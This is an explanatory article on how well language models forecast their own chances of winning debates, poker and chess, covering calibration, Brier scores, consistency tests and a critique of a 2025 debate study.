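# Language models predicting their own chances of winning games and competitive tasks

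## What it means to forecast one's own win, and how forecasts are scored

A win forecast is a player's stated probability that it will win a given contest. Researchers have begun asking large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for these forecasts and comparing them with the results. The contests include debates, board and card games, and simulated conflicts. The comparison has some practical importance because a player that overrates its chances will enter contests it should avoid and reject settlements it should accept.

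Suppose two copies of one model play many games against each other (self-matches), and each copy always puts its chance of winning at 73%. If the game has no draws, exactly one copy wins each time, so each wins half the games on average, provided they take turns at any favoured side. Their forecasts are therefore 23 percentage points too high. Skill at the game can't justify the higher forecasts, because the opponent is equally skilled.

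In a single game, though, two copies can both reasonably claim a 73% chance of winning if each has private information, such as its own cards.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it wins. For example, it should win about 70% of the contests in which it gives itself a 70% chance. Overconfidence here means that its average stated chance of success is higher than its actual success rate.

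Judging a forecast requires the base rate, which is how often a player or side wins over many contests of the same kind. The base rate is 50% when a model plays itself, but between different models it has to be measured from actual games. In the poker matches of *Game Arena* (2026), a set of competitions between language models, Claude Opus 4.5 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 59% of the time, so a fair forecast for Sonnet before that match would have been about 41%. GPT-5.2 beat every opponent, at rates from 57% to 76%. A forecast of 73% from GPT-5.2 would have been close to right against the opponent it beat most often, but far too high against the one it beat least often.

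A model that answers 50% before every match against itself is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't show which games it will win. That requires discrimination, which is how well forecasts separate the contests a player wins from those it loses, whatever their average level. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen won contest had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen lost one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a player could add ten points to every forecast and ruin its calibration without changing its AUROC.

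Calibration and discrimination can also move in opposite directions. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that models were underconfident in weighing evidence but still separated true from false better than chance. Instructing them to start from a prior of 0.5, which matched the base rate, improved calibration modestly but hurt discrimination. Similarly, telling a player that its odds are even may bring its average forecast closer to its actual win rate but make its forecasts worse at distinguishing wins from losses.

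The Brier score combines both properties in one number. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, so lower scores are better. The copy that states 73% when its true chance is 50% has a squared error of (1 − 0.73)² = 0.0729 if it wins and 0.73² = 0.5329 if it loses. Each happens half the time, so its expected score is 0.303. If it had stated 50%, it would have scored 0.25 whether it won or lost.

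The difference, 0.053, is the square of the 23-point error. In general, a player with true chance *p* that states *f* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². The first term reflects the luck in the contest, which no forecaster can remove. The second is the penalty for misstating the odds. It is zero only when *f* equals *p*, so the best strategy for a player that wants a good score is to state the chance it believes it has.

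Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, designed the score so that weather forecasters would not be tempted to hedge or play the system. His original version adds the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and every figure above doubles. In his example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. A forecaster who cannot tell rainy occasions from dry ones does best by stating 30% every time, which scores 0.42. The ten actual forecasts scored 0.19 because they did distinguish between the two.

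The score to beat is therefore the one from always forecasting the base rate, which is 0.25 in a self-match. A model with strong discrimination can score below 0.25 even when its average forecast is well above 50%, so a good Brier score does not rule out a bias towards predicting wins.

### When both players can be right

Only one of two opponents can win, but both can forecast a better than even chance without either making an error. A forecast gives the odds based on what one player knows, and the two players may know different things. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, are therefore mistaken when they call it "a logical impossibility" for both sides of a debate to put their chances above 75%.

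Two opponents can both be right to forecast a better than even chance of winning when each has private information. Suppose two players each draw a random number between 0 and 1 and see only their own, and the higher number wins. A player holding 0.8 should forecast an 80% chance of winning, because the opponent's number falls below 0.8 with probability 0.8. The correct forecast is always the player's own number. In a quarter of games, both players draw more than 0.5, so both correctly forecast a better than even chance. In one game out of 16 (a quarter times a quarter), both draw at least 0.75 and correctly forecast at least a 75% chance.

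No player in this game is overconfident. For example, a player wins about 80% of the games in which it states about an 80% chance of winning. The forecasts are also informative. Their expected Brier score is 1/6, compared with 0.25 for a player that ignores its number, and their AUROC is 5/6.

Suppose an analyst selects only the games in which both players claimed at least a 75% chance of winning. The average claim in those games is 87.5%, but each player wins only half of them. The selection makes the players look grossly overconfident even if both are calibrated. Neither player could have selected these games, because doing so requires knowing both claims. Calibration concerns games grouped by one player's claim, and an observer who sees both claims knows more than either player. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) uses this extra information, since two experts' calibrated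 reports can together reveal a sharper probability than either report alone.

If two players have no private information and start from the same view of the odds, they must give the same probability to the event "A wins", so their win forecasts must sum to 100% in every game.

*Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann. It states that rational agents with a common prior cannot hold different probabilities for the same event once those probabilities are common knowledge, even if their evidence differs. (Common knowledge means that each agent knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on.) In the number-drawing game, two players who announced 80% and 90% could not both keep those forecasts, because each announcement reveals the number that player drew.

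An opponent's behaviour can also reveal information. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) describes a game similar to the number-drawing game. Alice and Bob each roll a die in private, and the higher roll wins. Either may decline to play, and playing costs a small fee. Alice would accept with a 4, 5 or 6 if she considered only her own die. But if Bob also accepts only with a 4 or better, her 4 can at best tie, so she should decline with a 4. Bob reasons the same way. A 5 can then at best tie, so both should decline with a 5 as well. If both accept only with a 6, they are certain to tie and lose the fee, so neither plays.

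Fey and Ramsay built on this to argue that optimism on both sides cannot by itself explain why states fight when they could settle. In reply, *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Cause of War* accepts their mathematics but argues that the result depends on two implausible assumptions, and that relaxing either one makes such wars possible again. For win forecasts, an opponent's willingness to play is evidence only if the opponent could have refused. When an experimenter assigns the contest, as Prasad and Nguyen did, a player learns nothing from the opponent's presence, and private information can keep both players' forecasts high.

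### Tests over many games

If two players know different things, both may forecast a high chance of winning the same game without being biased. Over many games, however, private information can't explain every pattern of high forecasts. Three tests can show bias in two-player games without draws. None requires knowing who won, so they are useful when the result depends on a disputed judge.

The simplest test is the sum test, which requires the two sides' average forecasts over many games to sum to 100%. A calibrated player's average forecast equals its win rate, and the two win rates sum to 100% because every game has one winner. In the number-drawing game, each side averages 50%, however much its individual forecasts vary. If two copies of a model average 73% each, their forecasts sum to 146%, and private information cannot explain the extra 46 points.

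This also works when the sides are unequal. If one side wins 60% of games, its forecasts should average 60% and the other side's 40%. Forecasts can be inconsistent even when only one side's average exceeds 50%, a point Fey and Ramsay also make about the two sides in a war. Averages of 45% and 65%, for example, add up to 110%, just as 55% and 55% do.

If a game can end in a draw, forecasts also need to include the chance of a draw. In *Calibration in chess*, a blog post prompted by a question from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the statistician Andrew Gelman proposed asking both players for their chances of winning, drawing and losing. Because one player's win is the other's loss, the two players' stated chances of winning should, on average, add up to the same total as their stated chances of losing. Gelman guessed that among human players the total for winning would be larger.

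If the two sides' forecasts sum to more than 100%, at least one side is overconfident on average, and if they sum to less, at least one is underconfident. A sum of exactly 100% is only weak evidence of good forecasting, because one side's overconfidence can cancel the other's underconfidence, and players that name random numbers averaging 50% also reach 100% on average.

Under the one-third bound, two calibrated players can both claim at least a 75% chance of winning in at most one third of games. This report derives the bound, which is not a published theorem, although the first step is a special case of an inequality that *Contradictory predictions* (Burdzy and Pal, 2019) credits to the mathematician Jim Pitman.

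Let *a* be the share of all games in which player A claims at least 75%, *b* the share in which player B does, and *q* the share in which both do. Every game in the share *q* has a loser, and that loser had claimed at least 75%. Calibration limits how often this can happen. A loses at most a quarter of the games in which it makes the claim, which is at most *a*/4 of all games, and B likewise loses at most *b*/4. Hence

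*q* ≤ (*a* + *b*)/4.

The games in which at least one player makes the claim have the share *a* + *b* − *q*, subtracting *q* so as not to count the shared games twice. That share cannot exceed 1, so

*a* + *b* ≤ 1 + *q*.

Putting the second inequality into the first gives *q* ≤ (1 + *q*)/4, hence 3*q* ≤ 1, and *q* is at most one third.

A contrived game reaches the limit. A referee tosses a coin to decide the winner and then, in two games out of three, privately tells the loser that it has lost. Over 300 games, player A wins 150 and loses 150, and is told of 100 of its losses. It wins 150 of the other 200 games, so 75% is the right forecast when it is told nothing. The same is true for player B. In 100 of the 300 games neither player is told anything, so both forecast a 75% chance of winning.

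The argument works for any threshold *t* of 50% or more, and the limit is then (1 − *t*)/*t*.

| Each player claims at least | Largest share of games in which calibrated players can both do so | Share in the number-drawing game |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 96% | 24% |
| 60% | 67% | 16% |
| 75% | 33% | 6% |
| 90% | 11% | 1% |

The top row shows why "both sides thought they were ahead" is such weak evidence of overconfidence when players hold private information. The bound becomes restrictive only when both players claim a high chance of winning. It is also loose, because few real contests distribute information as oddly as the referee does, so two players can stay under one third and still be badly overconfident. If the players share all their information, the permitted share is zero for any threshold above 50%.

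Burdzy and Pal prove a limit on how often two experts who share a worldview but hold different information can disagree by a given margin. For δ below one half, the probability that their forecasts differ by at least 1 − δ is at most 2δ/(1 + δ). A gap of 80 percentage points or more can thus occur in at most a third of cases.

These limits apply to long-run shares, and a small sample can differ from them by chance. If the long-run share is one third, the share in 60 independent games will be 45% or more about one time in 25.

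The last test tracks how a forecast changes during a game. A rational player's forecast should not rise on average as play goes on. If a player expects its forecast to be 80% after ten moves, it already has reason to forecast 80%. Under the rule that Arieli and colleagues call the martingale condition, the average belief after new information must equal the belief before it. In the number-drawing game, a player's forecast starts at 50% and can be anywhere from 0% to 100% after the draw, but the average over all draws is still 50%. Both players' forecasts can rise in the same game, but they cannot both rise on average over many games if the starting forecasts were sound.

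This no-average-drift test has to include every game that began. If the analyst drops games that end early, the average forecast may rise merely because the players with little hope of winning are gone. An upward drift also doesn't show whether the early forecasts were too low or the later ones too high. The sum test can help decide. If the players' average forecasts already add up to more than 100% at the start, a rise takes them further from the truth, whereas a player that overestimated its chances at first but updated correctly on the evidence would tend to lower its forecasts.

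Language models break the martingale condition in other settings. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tracked how models' expressed beliefs changed as the models reasoned about future events, contested value questions and the acceptance of academic papers. A separate model read the transcripts and assigned each belief a number. The score is the slope from regressing the change in belief on the initial belief, and it should be zero for a rational reasoner. Positive slopes were widespread, meaning that models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned.

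This supports looking for predictable updates, but the slope does not measure an average rise. A player that added ten points to its forecast at every stage, whatever its starting forecast, would have a slope of zero and still fail the no-average-drift test. The questions He and colleagues used also had no opponent, so their result cannot substitute for evidence on win forecasts.

### What studies actually ask for

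Researchers rarely ask a model directly for its chance of winning the contest. They more often ask for the value of the current position or the chance of completing a task, and the three estimates are not interchangeable.

Predicting who will win a match is a different task when the model is not one of the players. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), models gave probabilities for football results, and the calibration curves showed no consistent bias. This suggests that a bias towards predicting one's own victory may not come from a general inability to estimate probabilities. It is limited evidence, because the curves average the forecasts of seven model versions, and opposite errors in individual models could cancel out.

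The value of a position is a judgment about the board or the cards. *ChessQA* (2025) presents a fixed chess position and asks for its value in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) from White's side, with five options from −400 to 400. The reference answers are based on a chess engine's scores. The model plays neither side, so it has no win of its own to overestimate. Even a correct evaluation does not give the chance of winning, which also depends on who plays the rest of the game. A reader of Gelman's post remarked that Garry Kasparov could probably beat him from a position that would be hopeless against a typical chess program.

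Poker comes closer, because the model holds one of the hands. *Poker Arena* (2026) compares a model's stated equity with a figure computed by simulation. Equity is the share of the pot that a hand would win on average if the remaining cards were dealt with no more betting. In real hands betting continues, and a player with 40% equity can win the whole pot by getting the opponent to fold. The scoring turns words into numbers by a fixed rule ("strong" counts as 0.70). It uses the absolute error, so it shows how far off a model is but not whether its claim is too high or too low.

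A model can also forecast its success at a task that has no opponent. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 Python programming tasks before attempting it. They measured overconfidence as the predicted success rate minus the true one, and discrimination by AUROC. Both measures apply unchanged to games. The sum test and the one-third bound do not apply to these tasks, because two models can each have a 90% chance of solving the same one, so the experimenter has to run the task to check the forecasts. The no-average-drift test still applies wherever a model restates its chances partway through a long task.

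## Debates between models: both sides expect to win

In May 2025, Prasad and Nguyen had ten language models debate public policy and asked each model after every speech how likely it was to win. Their study is the most direct experiment on win forecasts so far.

The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The six motions resembled those of school debating championships. One would have made US state governors face recall elections if enough voters signed a petition, and another would have put the G20 countries into a single carbon market. In each debate, one side argued for the motion (the proposition) and the other against it (the opposition). Different models debated each other 60 times, and there were another 60 self-matches, in which each model debated a copy of itself once on every motion.

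Each debater wrote an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, it made a "bet" from 0 to 100 that its opponent never saw. Prasad and Nguyen treat this bet as the debater's stated probability of winning. Within a round, neither side saw the other's speech before writing its own.

| When the debater bet | Speeches it had seen | Speech the opponent had written but it had not seen |
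|---|---|---|
| After the opening | Its own opening | Opponent's opening |
| After the rebuttal | Both openings, its own rebuttal | Opponent's rebuttal |
| After the closing | Both openings, both rebuttals, its own closing | Opponent's closing |

A debater's private information was therefore limited to its own latest speech and its private reasoning. By the last bet, it had seen five of the six speeches.

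The word "bet" is a possible weakness. A model that took the number as a stake could reasonably bet high without being very confident, since a gambler who is offered even odds and thinks they have a 60% chance of winning maximises their average winnings by staking everything. The models seem to have given probabilities instead, because their opening bets averaged 50.0% when the instructions put their chance of winning at 50%. It is less clear whether the bets reflect the models' reasoning, since Prasad and Nguyen found that the private reasoning sometimes did not match the bet.

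### Debates between different models

In the 60 debates between different models, the average forecast was 72.9% after the opening, 77.7% after the rebuttal and 83.3% after the closing. These averages cover both sides of every debate, so they should all be 50%. The two sides' forecasts should sum to 100%, but on average they summed to about 146% after the opening and 167% after the closing.

Differences in skill don't help explain why both sides expect to win. Some models do debate much better than others. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), OpenAI's o3 won 61% of its debates against Claude Sonnet 4, 69% against GPT-4o and 80% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. A forecast of 73% from o3 would have been roughly accurate against these opponents. But the weaker debaters' forecasts should then be low enough that the two sides' forecasts average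 50%.

The ten models' average opening confidence ranged from 65.4%, for Gemini 2.0 Flash, to 79.1%, for a small DeepSeek model. Gemini 2.0 Flash also lost most of its debates in the other study, which may not be a coincidence. But this is only one model in two experiments with different opponents, and 65% would still be far too high for a debater that usually loses.

The excess is also too large and too consistent to be due to chance. Forecasts by the same model resemble one another, so it is safer to count each model as one observation than to count all 120 forecasts. Even then, the average opening forecast is about 23 percentage points above 50%, with a standard error of about 1.6 points.

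### Could both debaters have been right?

In 37 of the 60 debates (61.7%), both sides put their chance of winning at 75% or more after their closing speeches. Prasad and Nguyen are wrong to call this a logical impossibility, because in any one debate each side may have just written an unusually strong closing speech that the other has not seen.

Over many debates, however, a share of 61.7% is well above the one-third limit for calibrated players. If the true share were one third and the debates were independent, the chance of seeing 37 or more out of 60 would be less than 1 in 100,000. The debates are not fully independent, since the same models and motions recur, but that could hardly explain a gap this large.

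The bound is also far more generous than this experiment warrants, because these debaters shared nearly everything by the time they made their last bets. A simple model gives an idea of what would be reasonable. Suppose that each of the six speeches has a strength drawn independently from the same bell curve, that debaters can judge strength accurately, and that the side with the higher total wins. At the last bet, a debater lacks only the strength of its opponent's closing. Measured in standard deviations of a single speech, let *s* be its lead after two rounds and *a* the strength of its own closing, relative to the average. Its correct forecast is then

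Φ(*s* + *a*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This reaches 75% when *s* + *a* is at least 0.67.

The opponent starts from −*s* and adds its own closing, *b*, so it can claim 75% only if *b* − *s* is at least 0.67. Adding the two conditions removes *s* and leaves *a* + *b* ≥ 1.35. The two closings combined must be well above average, and the debate must have been fairly close before them. By this calculation, both debaters should claim at least 75% in about 2% of debates.

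The model is crude, and its figure is low partly because it assumes that debaters who have read the same speech agree on how good it was. Real debaters may disagree, and such differences in taste can act like private information. But they would have to disagree a great deal to raise the figure from 2% to 62%.

Both debaters gave themselves more than a 50% chance in all 60 debates. (The paper's text gives 61.7% for this in one place, but its table shows that 61.7% is the share in which both sides made the higher claim.) The 60-out-of-60 count looks more dramatic than the previous count but is much weaker evidence. The bound allows both sides to forecast 51% or more in 96% of debates, and at that rate 60 out of 60 would happen by chance about 9% of the time.

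### Models against their own copies

When models debated copies of themselves, their average forecast of winning was 64.1% after the opening, 69.1% after the rebuttal and 75.2% after the closing. The two sides' forecasts therefore summed to about 128% at the start and 150% at the end. This overconfidence was less extreme than in debates between different models, but it is harder to justify because a model and its copy are equally capable.

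The averages conceal a wide spread.

| Model | Average opening forecast against other models | Average opening forecast against its copy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 14B | 79.1% | 76.7% |
| QwQ 32B | 78.8% | 70.8% |
| o3-mini | 77.5% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 75.0% | 67.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 74.6% | 54.6% |
| Qwen Max | 73.3% | 62.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 71.7% | 71.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.5% | 68.8% |
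| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.3% | 56.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.4% | 43.3% |
| All ten | 72.9% | 64.1% |

Nine of the ten models averaged above 50% against their copies. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 43.3%, but this is poor evidence of underconfidence. Its 12 forecasts were notably erratic, with a standard deviation of 27 points. That gives the average a standard error of about 8 points, so its true average could easily be 50%. DeepSeek Chat and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest to a sensible opening forecast while also being fairly consistent.

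The two columns differ most for Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek Chat, which each dropped by 20 points or more when debating a copy of themselves. Debaters made their opening bets before seeing anything from their opponents, so the opponents' arguments cannot explain the drop. The most likely explanation is that the instructions led the models to expect an equal opponent. If so, some models took this into account, while others, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 3, hardly reacted.

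In 21 of the 60 self-matches (35.0%), both copies ended by claiming at least a 75% chance of winning, one more match than the one-third bound allows. If the long-run share were exactly one third, 21 or more such matches would occur over 40% of the time, so this result doesn't show by itself that the models are overconfident. But 35.0% is far above the 2% from the simple model of speech strength, and the argument about differences in taste is weaker here because copies of one model presumably have much the same taste.

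The averages are better evidence of overconfidence because they don't depend on which debates happened to end with both sides confident, and private information cannot explain an average above 50%. With each model counted as one observation, average confidence at the opening was 14 percentage points above 50%, with a standard error of about 3 points. By the closing speech, it was 25 points above 50%.

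### Confidence rises during the debate

Forecasts rose by 10.3 points between the first and last bets in debates between different models, and by 11.1 points in self-matches. Every debate ran for the full three rounds, so the rise does not come from models with low forecasts dropping out. The models also fail the no-average-drift test. Their forecasts were already too high on average after the opening, and the rise made them worse.

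The individual forecasts should instead have spread further apart as the debate made it clearer who was ahead. A strong rebuttal, for example, should raise the forecast of the debater that wrote it and lower its opponent's.

In debates between different models, the standard deviation of the forecasts grew only from 7.9 points after the opening to 10.1 points after the closing. In the simple model described above, it would grow from about 16 points to about 40. That model overstates what can be expected because it assumes that debaters are excellent judges of each other's speeches, but the contrast suggests that the language models got little information from the transcript about who was winning.

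A narrow spread also limits how useful the forecasts can be as they stand. If subtracting the bias brought the average closing forecast to 50% and left the forecasts perfectly calibrated, a standard deviation of 10 points would give an expected Brier score of 0.24, only slightly better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. The forecasts could still distinguish winners from losers well, but measuring that requires knowing who won.

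The models again differed a good deal. Against other models, QwQ 32B's confidence in winning rose from 78.8% to 92.8%, and Gemma 3 27B's rose from 67.5% to about 88%. Gemini 2.0 Flash's confidence ended at 64.0%, slightly below where it began.

The design doesn't show why the bets rose. Between its first and second bets, a debater read its opponent's opening for the first time and wrote a rebuttal. It may have given too little weight to the opponent's case, or judged that case fairly but overrated its own rebuttal. An extra bet, made after reading the opponent's speech but before answering it, would distinguish these explanations.

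In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated causal reasoning questions and stated their confidence in their answers. A model's confidence did not fall when it defended its answer against criticism, and it usually rose considerably when the opponent persuaded it to switch. This resembles the pattern in the policy debates.

The resemblance is only partial, because confidence in an answer is not a forecast of winning. Two models that agree on an answer can both be right, and their agreement is some evidence that they are. *CRAwDAD* reports 577 cases in which the first speaker began with a wrong answer and more than 90% confidence, and the debate corrected it. Higher confidence after the debate is reasonable in such cases.

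### Who won the debates?

Prasad and Nguyen could not determine who had won the debates because the juries of language models they used as judges disagreed with each other. This does not affect the results of the three tests, but it means they could not calculate a trustworthy Brier score or AUROC, or say firmly whether the more confident debater was more likely to win.

The opposition won 43 of the 60 debates (71.7%). If the two sides had even chances, the opposition would win at least that many less than one time in a thousand. Prasad and Nguyen use 50% as the rational baseline, which is right for the average over both sides. But if the verdicts are sound, a debater given only its side should have put its chance of winning at about 72% for the opposition and 28% for the proposition.

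The average opening forecast of 72.9% would have been almost exactly right for an opposition debater but about 45 points too high for a proposition debater. The paper does not report forecasts by side, so we can't tell whether the models noticed the opposition's advantage. Still, the averages imply that the proposition was overconfident. Even if every opposition debater had opened with a forecast of 100%, the proposition's average would have to be 45.8% to produce the overall average of 72.9%. By the closing speeches, the corresponding minimum is 66.5%. Both are well above the proposition's 28% win rate.

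The opposition's advantage may come more from the AI juries than from the debates themselves. The opposition spoke second in each round, and AI judges can be sensitive to order. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gave AI judges the same debates with the arguments in both orders, and for some judges the order determined whether a debate raised or lowered their accuracy. Accuracy fell mainly when the argument for the correct statement came second, which suggests a preference for the first speaker. That preference would have helped the proposition. The size of the effect varied with the judge and the format, so an order effect is still possible in the policy debates, but its direction is uncertain.

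The motions may also explain the opposition's advantage. Several required the proposition to defend a detailed scheme with specific thresholds, and finding a fault in such a scheme is usually easier than defending all of it. Judging every transcript with the speeches in both orders would help separate the two explanations. If the opposition kept its advantage whichever speech came first, the motions would be the more likely cause.

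Human judges would be a further improvement. Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, in *This House Debates AI*, set the model Llama 3.1 405B against 20 experienced human debaters in 100 debates, and five people independently judged each one. Adding private bets to that format would let researchers check the forecasts against results that don't depend on a language model's opinion. Five judges will sometimes split as well, but a debate that goes three to two was probably close, so a forecast of 95% from either side would be hard to defend.

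### A four-round trial and the lack of replications

One result in the appendices does not fit the others. When Prasad and Nguyen ran a four-round trial with five of the models, the opening forecasts averaged only 49.7%. They attribute this to the choice of models, but that cannot be the reason, because the same five averaged 72.7% in the main experiment. The extra round does not easily explain it either, unless expecting a longer debate makes a model much less confident.

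An average of 49.7% satisfies the sum test. Some detail of the set-up apparently moved the opening forecast by more than 20 points, which is about as large as the bias in the main experiment, but it is not clear which detail. Until someone explains the difference, the 72.9% should not be treated as a fixed property of these models.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published replication with newer models, and no other study of debates that collects private win forecasts from both sides. The closest later work on models playing games, *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), examines their beliefs when information is hidden. All ten debaters date from 2024 or early 2025, and several were small or inexpensive even then. It is unknown whether the strongest current models would also forecast a 73% chance of winning before hearing from the other side. Testing this would take few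 resources, because debates between a model and itself need no jury.

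## Chess: stated chances checked against engines and hidden pieces

Prasad and Nguyen could not establish who had won their debates, but chess games have undisputed results, and a chess engine (a program built to play chess) can estimate the odds at any point in a game. That should make chess well suited to checking win forecasts, but researchers have mostly asked language models to judge positions as onlookers. The closest thing to a win forecast from a model that is playing comes from a chess variant in which the piece to capture is hidden.

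### From an engine evaluation to a chance of winning

An engine evaluation is a score in centipawns, usually given from White's side, so +200 means that White is better by about two pawns. The chess site Lichess converts a score *c* into a chance of winning with a formula based on real games. In simplified form it is

Win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × *c*)).

For a score of +200, the exponent is −0.736 and e^(−0.736) is 0.479, so White's chance is 100/1.479, or about 68%. A level position gives 50%, and a lead of four pawns gives 81%. The average forecast of 73% that debaters made after their opening speeches corresponds to a score of about 270 centipawns, as if both players started a game believing they were almost three pawns ahead.

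The two sides' chances under this formula always add up to 100%, with no separate chance for a draw, so the result is best read as an expected score in which a draw counts as half a win.

The chance of winning also depends on who is playing. Lichess bases its conversion on games between strong players rated 2300. The developers of Stockfish, the engine Lichess uses, have a different conversion based on games between equally strong copies of Stockfish. In theirs, an advantage of one pawn means a 50% chance of winning, and a level position means an almost certain draw. They add that a player can win from a worse position if the opponent is weak.

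Many language models have this weakness. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) counted a move as a blunder if it cut the player's Lichess winning chance by at least 30 percentage points. GPT-4.1 mini blundered on 31% of its moves and o4-mini, at its medium reasoning setting, on 4%. If blunders were independent, GPT-4.1 mini would get through ten moves without one only 2% of the time, compared with 65% for o4-mini. A two-pawn lead does little to improve the winning chances of a player that will probably lose the lead through a blunder.

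The conversion can also understate a player's chances. In the chess matches of *Game Arena*, the engine's estimates started out roughly even and diverged in the middle of the game, when Gemini 3 Pro's estimated chance of winning rose to near certainty in most of its matches. A 90% forecast from Gemini 3 Pro after five moves against one of the weaker models would have been about right, although the engine would have put the position near 50%.

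A model's stated chance of winning should be checked against the share of games it goes on to win against the same opponent from positions with the same engine evaluation. Estimating that share takes many games, and the formula that converts engine evaluations into winning chances is only a rough substitute.

### How well models judge positions

In *ChessQA*, GPT-5 with extended reasoning correctly answered 40% of the multiple-choice questions about the value of a position, compared with 20% for guessing. It scored 97% on questions about the rules and the state of the board, so it could apply the rules but struggled to judge who was winning.

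On the Lichess formula, the five options, from −400 to +400 centipawns, put White's chances at 19%, 32%, 50%, 68% and 81%. The scoring treats all wrong answers alike, so picking 0 when the answer is +200 counts the same as picking −400 when it is +400, and the score doesn't show whether a model is too optimistic about either side. Each option is correct for 100 of the 500 positions, so an unbiased model's answers should average about zero. A positive average would show a lean towards White, but not towards the model's own side, because it isn't playing.

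Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether six models evaluated equivalent positions consistently. In one test they took positions from random play and swapped the colours. White's pieces became Black's, the board flipped, and the turn passed to the other side. This changes only the names of the sides, so an evaluation of +25 should become −25. They measured inconsistency as the absolute value of the sum of the two evaluations, which is zero for a perfectly consistent model. They also measured how far the evaluations were from Stockfish's.

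| Model | Average colour-swap gap (centipawns) | Average distance from Stockfish, random play | Average distance from Stockfish, early positions in real games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 199 | 340 | 114 |
| GPT-5.1 | 217 | 340 | 112 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 254 | 384 | 189 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 368 | 361 | 130 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 777 | 624 | 200 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 786 | 609 | 533 |

These averages leave out scores high enough to imply a forced checkmate. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 578 such scores among 2,376 answers about positions where Stockfish found no forced mate, while GPT-5.1 gave 10 among 2,822. A forced mate means certain victory for one side, so Gemini 2.5 Flash was often extremely overconfident about one player's chances. The published counts don't show whether it favoured the side to move.

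The colour swap can't reveal a lean towards the side to move either. Let *V* be the correct evaluation of the original position from White's side. A model that favours White by *w* centipawns gives *V* + *w* for the original position and −*V* + *w* for the swapped one. These add up to 2*w*, so the swap reveals the lean. A model that favours the side to move by *m* centipawns gives *V* + *m* when White is to move and −*V* − *m* after the swap, when Black is to move. These add up to zero, just as they would for a model with no lean. This lean matters most for win forecasts because a model in a game normally assesses the position on its own turn.

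The distances from Stockfish limit how far a model could lean toward the side to move, since its average signed error can't exceed its average absolute error. In early positions from real games, GPT-5.1 was off by 112 centipawns on average. An average lean of that size would raise a 50% chance to about 60%, and this 10-point rise is less than half the 23-point excess in the debates. The limit is almost the same for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Grok 4.1 Fast it is 533 centipawns, enough to raise 50% to 88%, so the data rule out very little for that model.

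The actual lean could be zero for all six models. Hu and colleagues have released the raw answers, so anyone could calculate it without querying the models again. The result would still only describe models judging games as onlookers, and a model might be more optimistic when it is playing one of the sides.

Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, provide some evidence on whether newer models can tell good moves from bad ones. They asked models to explain a move to a club player and checked whether the explanation called the move good or bad. Of 265 moves, the engine classed 41 as mistakes or blunders. Without an engine to consult, GPT-5.4 criticised 39 moves and Claude Opus 4.7 criticised 40, close to the engine's total. But only 5 of the moves GPT-5.4 criticised and 9 of those Claude criticised were among the engine's 41. Choosing 39 moves at random would have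 caught about 6 bad ones.

GPT-5.4 thus resembled a forecaster that states the base rate accurately but cannot tell likely events from unlikely ones. Two smaller Qwen models criticised 82 and 91 moves, about twice as many as they should have. None of these four models was lenient towards the player, although leniency would be expected if models generally overrated the side making the move. However, they were discussing other players' moves and may be more lenient about their own.

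### A capture as a forecast of winning

Bhushan Joshi's *Confident at the moment of action* (August 2026) uses a variant called Regent Chess, in which capturing the opponent's Regent wins the game immediately. Each side's king starts as the Regent. From its fourth turn, a player may pass the status to any of its other pieces, and may do so again after 15 more moves. Passing the status doesn't use up a turn, and the opponent isn't told about it.

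On every turn, the model chose a move and listed the squares it considered most likely to hold the opponent's Regent, with a probability for each. The opponent was a program that followed fixed rules. The software recorded the Regent's actual position, so Joshi could check each probability.

If a model captures a piece to which it assigns a 70% chance of being the Regent, that figure is in effect its forecast of winning on that move. This is narrower than a forecast of winning the whole game, because a model that captures the wrong piece can still win later. It is still a chance of victory stated during the game, and it can be checked against an exact record.

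Most of the data come from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Joshi chose because it was cheap to run. In the first batch of games, the model made 22 captures with a stated probability of at least 50%, and none of them took the Regent. Joshi ran a second batch to see whether the result would hold, and 1 of 40 such captures took the Regent. The combined rate was 1 in 62, or 1.6%. If the probabilities had been calibrated, at least 31 of the 62 captures should have won the game on average.

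Joshi compared the model with a uniform guess that gives the same probability to each of the opponent's remaining pieces, or about 8% each when 12 are left. The model's Brier score on its captures was 0.1445, against 0.0203 for the uniform guess (lower is better). The model's score was 7.1 times the uniform guess's in both batches.

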